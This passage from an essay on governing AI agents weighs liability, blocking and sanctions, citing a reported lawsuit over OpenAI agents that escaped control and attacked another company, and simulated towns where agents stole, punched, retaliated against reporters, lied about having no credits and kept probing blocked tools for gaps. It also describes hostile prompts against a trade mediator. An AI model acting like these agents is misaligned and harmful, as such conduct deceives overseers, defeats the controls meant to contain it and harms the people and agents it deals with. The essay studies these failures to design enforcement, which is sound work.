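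By that test, the operator should pay when the breach follows from something it chose, such as the goal, tools, permissions or deadline. An operator that writes an urgent request, like the one that cut compliance in Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing test, can foresee a breach and easily prevent it by leaving out the deadline. The developer should pay when the same fault appears under ordinary instructions from many operators, because only the developer can repair the model. It should also pay if it knew of a fault and didn't warn operators. When both could have prevented the harm, charging only one gives the other too little reason to take care.

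Idowu and colleagues object that investigators can rarely trace a bad outcome to particular parts of a model or its training, so a penalty may unfairly punish a company for behaviour nobody programmed. This is a strong argument against treating the company as a deliberate wrongdoer, but a weaker one against making it pay compensation, since a company that expects to pay for whatever its agents do has a reason to test them first. However, that expectation may also lead the company not to offer a useful agent.

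Some legal scholars propose placing legal duties on agents themselves, without making them legal persons. Developers would then have to build agents that refuse to break certain laws, and courts would have a standard for judging an agent's conduct. Compensation would still have to come from an operator, a developer, an insurer or a deposit.

### Operators too poor to pay

A penalty on the operator doesn't work if the operator has too little money to pay it. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability the same as one that creates a $30,000 liability. Lawyers call such a party judgment proof. A student who rents a capable agent for a few dollars an hour is a good example.

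Suppose this operator could spend $2,500 on extra tests of its agent that would cut the chance of the $100,000 accident from 10% to 3%. The tests would prevent $7,000 of expected harm, so they are well worth doing. Under strict liability, where the operator pays for any harm whether or not it was careful, the tests save it at most 7% of $30,000, or $2,100, so it skips them. Under a negligence rule, a careful operator owes nothing even if the accident happens. The tests then save it the whole expected payment of 10% of $30,000, or $3,000, so it runs them.

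Shavell proves the general result that a negligence rule can produce proper care from parties with limited assets where strict liability doesn't. But a negligence rule requires a court to determine what proper care would have been, and nobody has settled that for AI agents. Below some level of assets, neither rule is enough. This operator, for example, would skip the tests under both if it had $20,000 to lose.

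The operator could buy insurance, but few would do so voluntarily, because seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses the operator would never have borne. If the law makes insurance compulsory, even a poor operator has to pay a premium that reflects the expected harm. This works well if insurers can see how careful their customers are and price accordingly, but it may make things worse if they can't. Shavell imagines an electricity company worth $200 million that must carry $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant. Once insured, it might skimp on inspections and training that it would have paid for if its own $200 million had been at risk.

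Insurers of AI agents could be in a fairly good position, because they can check whether an operator keeps logs, limits permissions and installs the latest version of a model. They would find it harder to judge whether a developer's safety testing was thorough or just took a long time.

Another option is to admit only operators with substantial assets. This shuts out people who would have behaved well, as Shavell (2005) also warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*. His earlier paper gives the example of a chemical plant that might do several million dollars of damage but has an expected harm of only about $100,000, because accidents are rare. A rule that demands $2 million in assets excludes an owner who could easily pay $100,000. Regulators can instead require specific precautions, if they know which ones are needed. But an operator that follows the rules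 then has no reason to count the remaining harm when it decides how many agents to run.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July attack by its agents on another AI company, Hugging Face. The case shows how a government tries to penalise a company for what its agents did. OpenAI had built the agents and was testing them itself, so nobody has to divide the blame between developer and operator. The defendants in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

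California relies on two existing laws, one against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and one against public nuisances, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI allegedly removed protections from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The allegations are unproven, and an OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The company says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

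According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state is seeking a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and court orders to stop the practices. The size of the penalty depends on what counts as one violation. The complaint says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalty would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. Counting every misled customer would produce a very different sum.

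Giving up the profits would not be enough to deter a company either, because a company that loses its gain only when caught still comes out ahead on average. The court orders probably matter most, because they could change how OpenAI tests its agents and don't depend on setting the right financial penalty.

The suit also illustrates how liability can discourage disclosure. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents. A company that expects each disclosure to become evidence against it has a reason to disclose less, and other developers then learn less about how agents escape control. A lower penalty for incidents that a company reports promptly would weaken that reason, much as leniency does for cartel members who report the cartel.

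### Identifiers and privacy

The simplest way to stop operators from changing names is to make every agent carry an identifier linked to a verified person or company, as in the shared identity systems that Reid and colleagues list. The main objection is privacy. Competitors could track an operator across markets and work out its plans. Friedman and Resnick point to online support groups for people with AIDS, which could not function if members had to reveal who they were. An agent that asks medical questions for someone would also expose that person.

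They propose a compromise that they call a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. Each person gets one name per market or community, unrelated to the real one, and can't get a second. The method relies on a form of digital signature, which they explain with paper:

1. The applicant writes a new name on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper and signs the outside.
2. An intermediary checks the signature, confirms that this person has not applied before and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies its signature on to the letter.
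3. The applicant takes out the letter and uses it to prove that the name is valid.

The intermediary knows who has a permanent name but not which name is whose. It could guess by watching which new name appears soon after someone applies, so applicants should wait a random time before using theirs. People may go on using ordinary names, but others will distrust those who do, since anyone who means to behave well has a reason to take a permanent one. In the model, this restores full cooperation without dues or fees, so poor players can join.

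For AI agents, the certificate would have to belong to the operator and cover all of its agents in that market, or each copy could apply for its own. Even then, the scheme depends on the intermediary being able to tell applicants apart. People are hard to duplicate, but in many places anyone can register a company cheaply and quickly. A new company with one agent and no assets can abandon its name and has nothing to pay damages with, so it escapes both a bad reputation and liability. Courts sometimes make the owners of such a company pay, if the owners can be found.

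Private names also conflict with liability. If nobody can link a name to its operator, a victim can only claim the deposit and damage the name's reputation. That may be enough if the victim bought a worthless file, but not if an attack cost them millions. A market that allows such risks would need some way to reveal the operator, perhaps on a court's order, and operators would have to trust whoever holds the key that links them to their names.

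Dues make entry harder for newcomers, deposits for operators without spare money, and insurance for those without a track record. Established companies can afford all three and gain from having fewer competitors, so they have a reason to ask for stricter rules than safety requires. A market can make entry easier by tying the size of the deposit to what an agent is allowed to do. An agent that may spend only $50 a day needs a very small deposit, so a student could run one.

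## Blocking an act instead of punishing it

If an agent has a daily spending limit of $50, software can refuse any payment that would take it over the limit, so nobody has to detect a breach, prove it or collect a fine afterwards. Researchers who study rule-governed software agents use "regimentation" for prevention, where the system makes a breach impossible, and "enforcement" for sanctions, where the agent is free to break the rule but is penalised later.

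Sanctions are meant to make the expected penalty larger than the gain. Blocking the act removes the gain, so it also works on agents that have nothing to lose, ignore penalties or will soon be deleted. It is the better defence when a single breach would gain an agent more than any fine could recover.

The drawbacks of blocking acts have long been known. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) points out that controlling every action in advance is often difficult or impossible. *Governing Governance* (2017) adds that prevention rules out justified exceptions, such as breaking the speed limit in an emergency. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) treats the agents' lost autonomy as a drawback in itself.

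### What a machine can check beforehand

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that sends emails and moves money. Software can enforce a cap on daily transfers by keeping a running total, and can stop all messages once the user withdraws permission. A ban on emailing personal data to strangers is harder to enforce, because something has to judge whether a passage counts as personal data, and it will make mistakes.

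A system that can only allow or block each act can't enforce some rules, even if it judges every act perfectly. Suppose every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. When the agent asks to pay, the confirmation hasn't happened yet, so the system must either allow a payment that may never be confirmed or block one that might have been. A system that can hold the money until the confirmation arrives avoids this problem, as an escrow account does.

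Many practical rules are easy to check. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents. In 85% of them it found no rule precise enough to verify, because the benchmark either gave no rules or relied on undefined words such as "unsafe". In three benchmarks that did have precise rules, software could enforce 74% of the requirements, and 95% of those needed only a simple check, such as refusing to cancel a flight that the passenger has already taken.

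When these rules appeared only in the prompt, agents broke them in 20% to 78% of tasks. With the checks in place, agents completed at least as many tasks as before, perhaps because a refusal prompts an agent to try something else. But all three benchmarks cover narrow jobs, and the share of checkable rules would probably be lower for an agent that can do anything on a computer.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) goes further by proving mathematically that its checker applies the formal rules correctly. On one benchmark, no forbidden action got through, and task success didn't change significantly. The proof doesn't cover the translation of the written policy into logic, which a language model drafted and people corrected. Two of the rules came out stricter than intended.

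When applying a rule takes judgement, a gate can still help if breaking the rule does enough harm. Suppose 100 of an agent's 10,000 emails contain personal data, and a judging model catches 95% of them but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. The gate then blocks 95 leaks and 198 harmless emails. This is better than having no gate if a leak does more than about twice as much damage as losing a harmless email.

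A stricter setting catches more leaks but also blocks more harmless mail. Ray shows that past a certain point, only better information can improve this trade-off, however well the judge uses the information it has. Blocking also changes what agents try next, so error rates measured on old logs may not hold once the gate is running.

### A town with laws and no police

The company Emergence AI built a simulated town, Emergence World, to study what agents do over weeks instead of minutes. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five copies of the town for up to 15 days, each with ten agents. The copies differed only in the models behind the agents. Each agent had a job, more than 120 tools and an energy level, and it died if its energy reached zero. The agents could change the rules with a 70% vote at the town hall.

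The agents' instructions banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, and the descriptions of the relevant tools repeated the ban. But the tools for punching, stealing and burning down buildings still worked. An agent could file a complaint at the police station, but this had no consequences. The instructions called violence criminal but also listed punching as a way to gain influence. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* gives the crime counts.

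| Model in the town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183, in about four days | 0 |
| Mixture of all four models | 352 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |

These figures come from one run per town. Emergence AI ran each set-up several times and reports that the numbers varied but the general outcome stayed the same. Most of the agents that died seem to have run out of energy. Crime doesn't explain the deaths, since Gemini's agents all survived 683 crimes and GPT-5 mini's all died after two crimes.

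An agent's neighbours also affected its behaviour. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions when they lived only with one another, but 0.4% in the mixed town. For Claude agents, the rate rose from zero to 0.04%. Akkil and colleagues conclude that a town should not rely on each model to obey when software could make the forbidden tool unusable.

### Blocking and punishing in the same town

Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin tested that idea in *Guardrails Between Agents*. They could not get the original software, so they used the published prompts and logs to rebuild a smaller town with ten agents and 39 tools. All the agents ran on a Grok model, because the original Grok town had ended worst. Each agent took one turn per game hour.

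Their first three studies compared six arrangements:

- no enforcement
- a signed record of every action, which nobody used
- a block on all four crime tools (punching, intimidation, theft and arson)
- a block that applied only after a quota of crimes, based on Australian crime rates
- punishment after a report, with a chance of proof taken from police figures for New South Wales
- punishment after a report, with proof from the signed record

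Study 1 had 21 runs of three game days each, without punishment. With the full block there were no crimes, and the software refused 87 attempts. Signed records alone made no clear difference. Runs with them averaged 8.7 crimes and runs without them averaged 12.3, but the runs without them ranged from 0 to 33. One of the three towns with a full block still collapsed because its agents ran out of energy.

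A full block guarantees that no crimes occur, because the blocked tool never works. The attempts are more informative. They continued under the block, and one agent, Anchor, made 73 of the 87.

Study 2 added punishment and made crime more rewarding, over 26 runs. Victims rarely reported crimes because they had to walk to the police station to do so. Study 3 let them report from anywhere. It had ten complete runs of two game days each, plus two that stopped early when they reached a spending limit. Each row of the table totals five runs.

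| Study and arrangement | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Proven | Later crimes against reporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2: no enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: punishment, witnesses | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 | 28 |
| 2: punishment, signed record | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 33 |
| 2: full block | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3: punishment, witnesses | 154 | 28 | 50 | 21 | 15 |
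| 3: punishment, signed record | 118 | 11 | 39 | 36 | 17 |

The signed record was much better evidence than witnesses, proving 92% of reports in Study 3 compared with 42%. The three reports it didn't prove matched no crime. But punishment did not stop the main offender, Anchor, which received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Agents that offended again after a sanction typically did so within one game hour (one turn). Offenders also attacked the agents that had reported them.

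This was a hard test for deterrence. Anchor's profile included an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict", partly through physical confrontations, and in its reasoning Anchor treated a report as more conflict rather than as a loss. The penalties were also too small. An act of intimidation gained 80 points of influence and a proven report took away 210, but victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes. Even if every report had been proven, the expected penalty would have been about 69 points, less than the gain. More than 38% of crimes would have had to be reported for the expected penalty to exceed the gain.

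The other nine agents may have responded as the theory predicts. In Study 2, they committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 with witnesses and 9 with the signed record. These numbers are small, and the prompts also differed, since agents under the signed record read that a reported crime is always proven. The drop could come from the proof itself, from being told about it, or from both.

These results are also limited because the researchers used one model and only three to five runs per arrangement, too few for tests of statistical significance. They designed the record-keeping protocol they were testing, though they registered their hypotheses in advance and published all the data. The agents had no way to attack the protocol. Because one honest program ran the whole town, an ordinary log and guard could have done the same job as the protocol.

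### Contracts and mediators

Agents can also agree to arrangements that make cheating impossible or unprofitable. *CoopEval* compared several such arrangements across six models and four games. One game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 3 while the cooperator earns 0.

A mediator is a program that plays for any agent that hands over its move, following a plan everyone can read beforehand. A good plan cooperates for both agents if both hand over their moves, and defects for an agent that hands over its move alone. Under this plan, an agent never earns less by handing over its move than by defecting, and if both hand over their moves, they get 2 each instead of the 1 each they would get if both defected.

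A contract instead changes the payoffs. If a lone defector must pay its victim 2, it ends up with 1 and the victim with 2, so each agent does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. The payment is a sanction, but the system automatically detects every breach and collects what is owed.

| Arrangement | Average score | After less successful models die out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
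| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners included | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, simple | 0.32 | – |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

As before, 0 is selfish play and 1 is full cooperation. The agents proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them. Mediators initially produced less cooperation than contracts, mainly because GPT-4o and the small Qwen model often failed to delegate their moves to the mediator. Mediators caught up once those models became less common.

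Reputation did badly partly because the models used it poorly. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the last round than with one that had no record, so a good record did little to help an agent.

Contracts scored at least as well as mediators in these games, which suggests that a penalty works about as well as prevention when detection and collection are certain. *CoopEval* also warns that the same tools could help agents collude. For example, a mediator that guarantees honest trades could also guarantee a price floor.

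Ng and Shen got a different ranking in their market of 18 agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could produce one of three goods and needed the other two, so it had to barter. Producing a unit lowered an agent's payoff by 1, and consuming a unit it needed raised it by 3. An agent that received an offer could accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. From round 51 the researchers added agents programmed to cheat, and by round 151 there were 16 of them. The table shows what the average honest agent earned.

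| Arrangement | Rounds 1–50, no added cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator that completes both sides of a trade | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Choosing one's trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Automatic warnings, fines and suspensions | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Talk only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
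| Complaints court | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

The mediator was free and took one step to use. If both agents handed a trade to it, neither could cheat. Contracts needed a proposal, a review and a signature for every trade, so agents made 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 in the market with talk alone. In *CoopEval*, agents agreed on one contract for a whole game, which may explain why contracts ranked first there and fifth here.

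Much of the ranking had appeared before any cheats arrived, so it reflects the burden each arrangement imposes as well as the protection it gives. Earnings under contracts started low but held up well under attack, rising by 16 between the first 50 rounds and the last 50.

Ng and Shen then gave the cheats a language model and tried six hostile prompts against the mediator. The most damaging prompt had the cheats cite real trades and add claims that nobody could check, for example that a partner was saving its best prices for someone else. They also flooded honest agents with tempting offers. Although the mediator could guarantee a trade, suspicious agents could still refuse to make one, and honest agents' earnings fell by 13%, to 1,350.

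Each result comes from a single run. One clumsy hostile prompt seemed to raise honest earnings by 14%. If chance can produce a swing that large, it could also explain the mediator's 15% lead over the second-best arrangement. The gap between the mediator and the court is much larger and less likely to be due to chance.

### What blocking costs

A block covers only the acts that someone thought to list. In one run of Study 1, agents used up their quota of intimidation and turned to punching. Agents in the peaceful Claude town committed no listed crimes, but Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases in which an agent begged for credits, claiming to have none left, when the town's accounts showed that it still had some. This was the highest number in any of the five towns. A block on crime tools would have missed every case because none involved a crime tool.

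Blocking can also make agents less useful. Hong and colleagues found no such loss, but *Guardrails Between Agents* cites a result in which agents solved 77% of test tasks with a security system called CaMeL and 84% without it. Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not measure how their block affected honest agents' usefulness, but the loss was probably small because the four tools they removed were ones honest agents had little reason to use. A ban on deleting files or contacting strangers would hinder honest agents far more.

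Even a perfect block on a command does not always prevent the harm. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) discusses agents that control buildings. Software can refuse a command that would let a flat get too cold, but the flat may still get too cold if the weather is worse than the model predicted. The system therefore needs a safe default for when it refuses a command, and someone has to keep watching after a command goes through. Checking requests one at a time also favours whichever agent asks first if several agents share a limited power supply.

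Whoever runs the block gains power over everyone else. In a fourth study by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, a dishonest host let its own agents' crimes through. An honest host can also make mistakes, and Ghoroghi argues that a wrongly blocked agent needs reasons, an appeal and a remedy, just as it would after a wrongful fine.

### Where sanctions are still needed

Prevention suits acts that software can recognise in advance and that would do serious or permanent harm. Sanctions have to cover harm done through permitted acts. A mediator can make sure a buyer gets its file and the seller gets its money, but if the file is worthless, somebody has to find that out later. Somebody also has to detect misleading messages, careless work and prices that look normal one by one but rise together.

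Sanctions are also better than blocks when it is valuable to allow exceptions. If a rule carries a fine, an agent can break it in an emergency and explain itself afterwards, and a judge can waive the fine. With a block, someone would have to list the emergencies beforehand or be available to override it at any hour.

A block works better with a penalty behind it. An agent loses almost nothing when an attempt is refused, so it can keep looking for a gap. If each new variation has a 1% chance of getting through, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed. Suspending an agent after several refusals would limit these attempts. It would have identified Anchor quickly, since Anchor made 109 of the 124 refused attempts under the full block in the first two studies. The threshold would have to allow for honest agents that run into a badly written rule.

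Finally, a block protects only the systems that use it. An operator can give its agent another route, such as a private payment account or a server outside the market, so that the request never reaches the software. The market then can't refuse the act and can only penalise the operator after the evasion is discovered.

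## Punishment by peers

When an operator in a market is caught evading a block, someone still has to impose the penalty. In a group without officials, ordinary members can do this through peer punishment, which means sanctioning one another at a loss to themselves. There is no central enforcer to bribe or capture, and the members who dealt with an offender often know best what it did. This leaves open why any member would accept that loss.

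### People pay to punish free riders

Fehr and Gächter (1999; journal version 2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that many people do pay to punish others. In their study, 112 students played the public goods game from the first section, again in groups of four with 20 tokens each. In half of the rounds, players then saw what each of the others had given and could assign each of them up to ten punishment points. Every point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, three points cost 4, and ten cost 30.

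The students both punished and contributed, though players who care only about money would do neither. Such players would not buy points in the last round, when they have nothing to gain from reforming a free rider. Everyone can foresee this, so the same reasoning rules out punishment and contributions in every earlier round. Some groups stayed together throughout, while the experimenters reshuffled the others every round.

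| Groups | Average contribution, no punishment | Average contribution, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same four players | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of the players in fixed groups gave everything they had. Without punishment, 53% of the same players gave nothing. Contributions jumped as soon as the experimenters introduced the punishment stage and dropped as soon as they removed it, so players seem to have expected others to punish.

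Players also punished mainly those who gave less than the others. In fixed groups, a player who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points on average, which took about two-thirds of that round's earnings. Players who gave more than the average received few points. After a sanction, players in fixed groups raised their contribution in the next round in 89% of cases, by an average of 4.6 tokens.

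In the first round, groups with punishment earned about 40% less than groups without it. Fixed groups with punishment earned more than those without it from the fourth round, but reshuffled groups did so only from the ninth. AI agents that meet for only a few deals would therefore bear the early losses from punishment and leave before it benefited them.

In the two economists' 2002 follow-up, no two players ever met twice, and each token spent on punishment took three from the target. Cooperation again flourished when players could punish and broke down when they could not. Punishers could not gain if a target then contributed more, because only strangers would benefit. The economists attributed the punishment to anger. In a questionnaire for the earlier study, people who imagined giving 16 tokens and then meeting a group member who had given 2 rated their anger at 5.7 out of 7 on average.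 *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment* reviews other experiments in which people punished free riders even when others could not immediately observe the punishment.

### Moving to the group with sanctions

The students in these experiments had no choice about the rules. In a 2006 experiment by Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach, participants chose each round between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. Only about a third chose sanctions at first. Contributions in the group without sanctions then collapsed, and its members moved to the other group. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which repeated the experiment with language models, cites an average contribution of 18.3 tokens out of 20 in the human experiment, with 92.9% of participants in the sanctioning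 group by the end.

This suggests how peer punishment could survive competition. Once nearly everyone contributes, there is little to punish, so members willing to punish earn almost as much as those who are not. People also join the sanctioning group because they can see that its members earn more, so nobody has to foresee this at the start.

### Punishing the wrong people

In 2008 Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter published results for the same game from 16 cities. In St. Gallen, Switzerland, punishment raised last-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens, according to data that *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses as a human benchmark. With punishment available, contributions averaged 18 tokens in Boston but fewer than 6 in Athens.

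The difference was largely due to antisocial punishment, in which people punish those who gave as much as they did or more. It was more common where the rule of law was weak and where people saw less wrong with dodging taxes or fares. Revenge probably explains part of it, since a free rider who loses tokens to an anonymous punisher can guess that a high contributor was responsible.

Antisocial punishment, which falls on contributors, has the same effect as false accusations in the deterrence condition, because both reduce the extra loss a free rider expects. Suppose a free rider expects to lose 15 tokens to punishment and a full contributor expects to lose 5. Free riding gains 12 tokens and adds only 10 to the expected loss, so the punishment doesn't deter it even though it is severe.

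Revenge becomes easier when the target knows who punished it. In a 2008 experiment, the economist Nikos Nikiforakis added a third stage in which players could punish their punishers. Players retaliated against about a quarter of all punishments. Contributors became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they did without punishment. *I Dare You to Punish Me*, a 2012 study of such vendettas, let players punish one another several times in a row. In the first round, contributors spent the most on punishing defectors. In later rounds, punishment no longer depended on what either side had contributed, and provocations began to affect it.

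Software agents can retaliate too. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town, offenders attacked the agents that had reported them. Hiding the punisher's name removes the obvious target, but offenders may then take revenge on contributors in general. Retaliation is more dangerous if the offender is stronger than its punishers.

### Do people punish like this outside the laboratory?

The philosopher Francesco Guala argued in 2012 that these experiments show what people can do in a laboratory but not how real communities sustain cooperation. In Guala's reading of the anthropological record, small societies mostly use gossip, ridicule and shunning, which require little sacrifice, and a person acting alone rarely sacrifices much to punish someone.

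Guala challenged the theory of strong reciprocity. Fehr and Henrich use this term for the willingness to repay gifts and punish unfair behaviour even in anonymous, one-off encounters with strangers. They argue that it is a real human tendency and point out that it persists in experiments with stakes of up to three months' income.

In a reply published with Guala's paper, Gächter argued that an effective threat seldom has to be carried out, so the experiments would lead us to expect punishment to be rare in the field. This is a fair point, but it makes the theory harder to test, because peaceful communities would look the same whether a threat of costly punishment or something else kept them in order. In another reply, Samuel Bowles, Robert Boyd and two colleagues argued that punishment outside the laboratory is often both costly and coordinated. Among the Turkana, herders in East Africa,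 if a man deserts a raiding party, others in his age group may beat him after the community has agreed that he deserves it.

Later experiments fit the idea that peers coordinate punishment. Baum and Richerson (2025), in *Cultural evolution in the laboratory*, had groups of ten students play a public goods game in which the effect of punishment depended on how many members joined in. Either each group could leave advice for the next, or some of its members stayed on to join it. Over successive generations of players, the groups learned to coordinate their punishment.

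Both sides of the dispute can accept that sanctions are easier to sustain when they place little burden on the punishers and many people take part. Refusing to deal with an offender meets both conditions for software agents, provided they can recognise the offender.

### Leaving the punishment to others

When agents share the cost of punishment, each can free-ride again by leaving the others to pay. In the public goods game, suppose three agents give everything and a fourth gives nothing, so the contributors earn 24 tokens each. A punishment that costs 6 tokens in total takes 18 from the free rider. The free rider then contributes in the next round, and everyone earns 32. The table shows the contributors' total earnings over both rounds.

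| Who pays for the punishment | Each contributor who pays | Each contributor who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 48 |
| One contributor pays 6 | 50 | 56 |
| All three pay 2 each | 54 | – |

A contributor that is sure nobody else will punish the free rider should do so itself, because it then ends up with 50 tokens instead of 48. But it would rather have another contributor punish, which would leave it with 56. If all three contributors wait for one another, the free rider goes unpunished. If the groups change after every round, a contributor has no selfish reason to punish, even when nobody else will. Punishing leaves it with 18 tokens instead of 24 in the first round, and the benefit goes to whichever agents are grouped with the reformed free rider next.

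If operators copy the agents that earn the most, agents that contribute but never punish will gradually replace those that do both. Nobody notices a problem while free riders are rare, but when they return, too few punishers may be left to stop them.

*Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, a 2018 study, measured people's willingness to cooperate and to punish separately. People inclined to free ride on others' contributions did not also leave punishment to others. Some selfish contributors may therefore be useful punishers, and a test that selects agents for generosity won't necessarily find the ones that will enforce a norm.

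### Punishing those who don't punish

In 1986, the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed addressing this problem by punishing anyone who sees a breach and lets it pass, a rule he called a metanorm. In the example above, an agent saves 2 tokens by not paying its share, so a penalty of 3 would make it pay. Each token spent on punishment removes three, so that penalty costs the others only 1 token.

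Axelrod tested the idea in a computer simulation. Each of 20 players had a level of boldness, which set how readily it cheated, and a level of vengefulness, which set how readily it punished. A player gained 3 points by cheating, and each of the others lost 1. A player who punished a cheat lost 2 points, and the cheat lost 9. The most successful players had more offspring, with small random changes. Vengefulness tended to die out because punishers lost points, and cheating then spread. When players could also punish those who ignored cheating, vengefulness stayed high and cheating became rare. But José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo later ran this version for much longer and found that the norm against cheating usually collapsed.

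A metanorm also raises the question of who punishes those who don't enforce it. Boyd and Peter Richerson addressed this in 1992 with a mathematical model of a strategy they called moralistic. A moralist cooperates and punishes anyone who fails to cooperate, to punish a free rider, or to punish someone who hadn't punished, so the same strategy covers every level of punishment. When everyone is a moralist and nobody makes a mistake, nobody has to punish anyone, so the strategy takes almost no effort to maintain.

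The moralist strategy is much harder to start. A single moralist in a group of free riders has to punish all of them and soon does worse than they do. The strategy is stable only if moralists are already common and punishment is harsh enough. Boyd and Richerson also found that punishers can survive alongside members that contribute but never punish and members that cooperate only after being punished. This works if one member gains more from the group's cooperation than it loses by forcing everyone else to cooperate. The lone punisher in the table is roughly in this position, since it loses 6 and gains 8. The loss grows with the number of members to be forced, so this arrangement suits small groups. Larger groups often collect money in advance to pay an enforcer.

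The title of their paper includes the evolution of cooperation "(or Anything Else)" because the argument does not require the norm to be useful. Suppose a norm makes every agent destroy 5 tokens a round. An agent that refuses saves 5 but loses 15 when the moralists punish it, and an agent that declines to punish a refusal also loses 15. Every agent then does best by destroying its tokens, and the whole group gets poorer. A price floor among sellers could last for the same reason.

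People do enforce harmful norms. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, a study from 2017, changed the public goods game so that contributing made the whole group worse off. In one version, players contributed an average of 0.7 units a round without punishment and 3.4 with it. High contributors did most of the punishing and low contributors received most of it, just as in the ordinary game. The players seem to have brought in a belief that giving is good and enforced it even though giving did harm in this game. A language model trained on human writing could easily pick up such a norm and enforce it where it does harm.

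### Reasoning models and the sanctioning group

In June 2025 Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues published their version of the 2006 experiment. Seven copies of a language model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose a group and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Agents in the sanctioning group could spend up to 20 more on sanctions. Each token spent on a reward gave the target 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3. Agents kept whatever they didn't spend, so they earned 40 each if nobody contributed and 52 if everyone contributed all 20.

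The table lists four ordinary models first, then five versions of reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering. "Low", "medium" and "high" refer to how much reasoning the model did.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose the sanctioning group | Gave 5 tokens or fewer | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 46.8 |
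| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high (one run) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 39.8 |

The reasoning models contributed less, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can make agents less cooperative. One o1-mini agent in a group without sanctions explained that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". But only o1-mini clearly avoided the sanctioning group and free rode over several runs. At medium effort, o3-mini always joined the sanctioning group and never free rode, though it contributed only about half of its tokens.

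Llama matched the human contribution level with a different mix of rewards and punishments. People in the 2006 experiment used 1.66 punishments for every reward, while every model used more rewards than punishments. GPT-4o never punished and had the highest earnings. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, whereas each token spent on punishment destroys four in total. Given what it contributed, o3-mini at high effort should have earned about 47.5 tokens a round, but it earned 37, which is less than it would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

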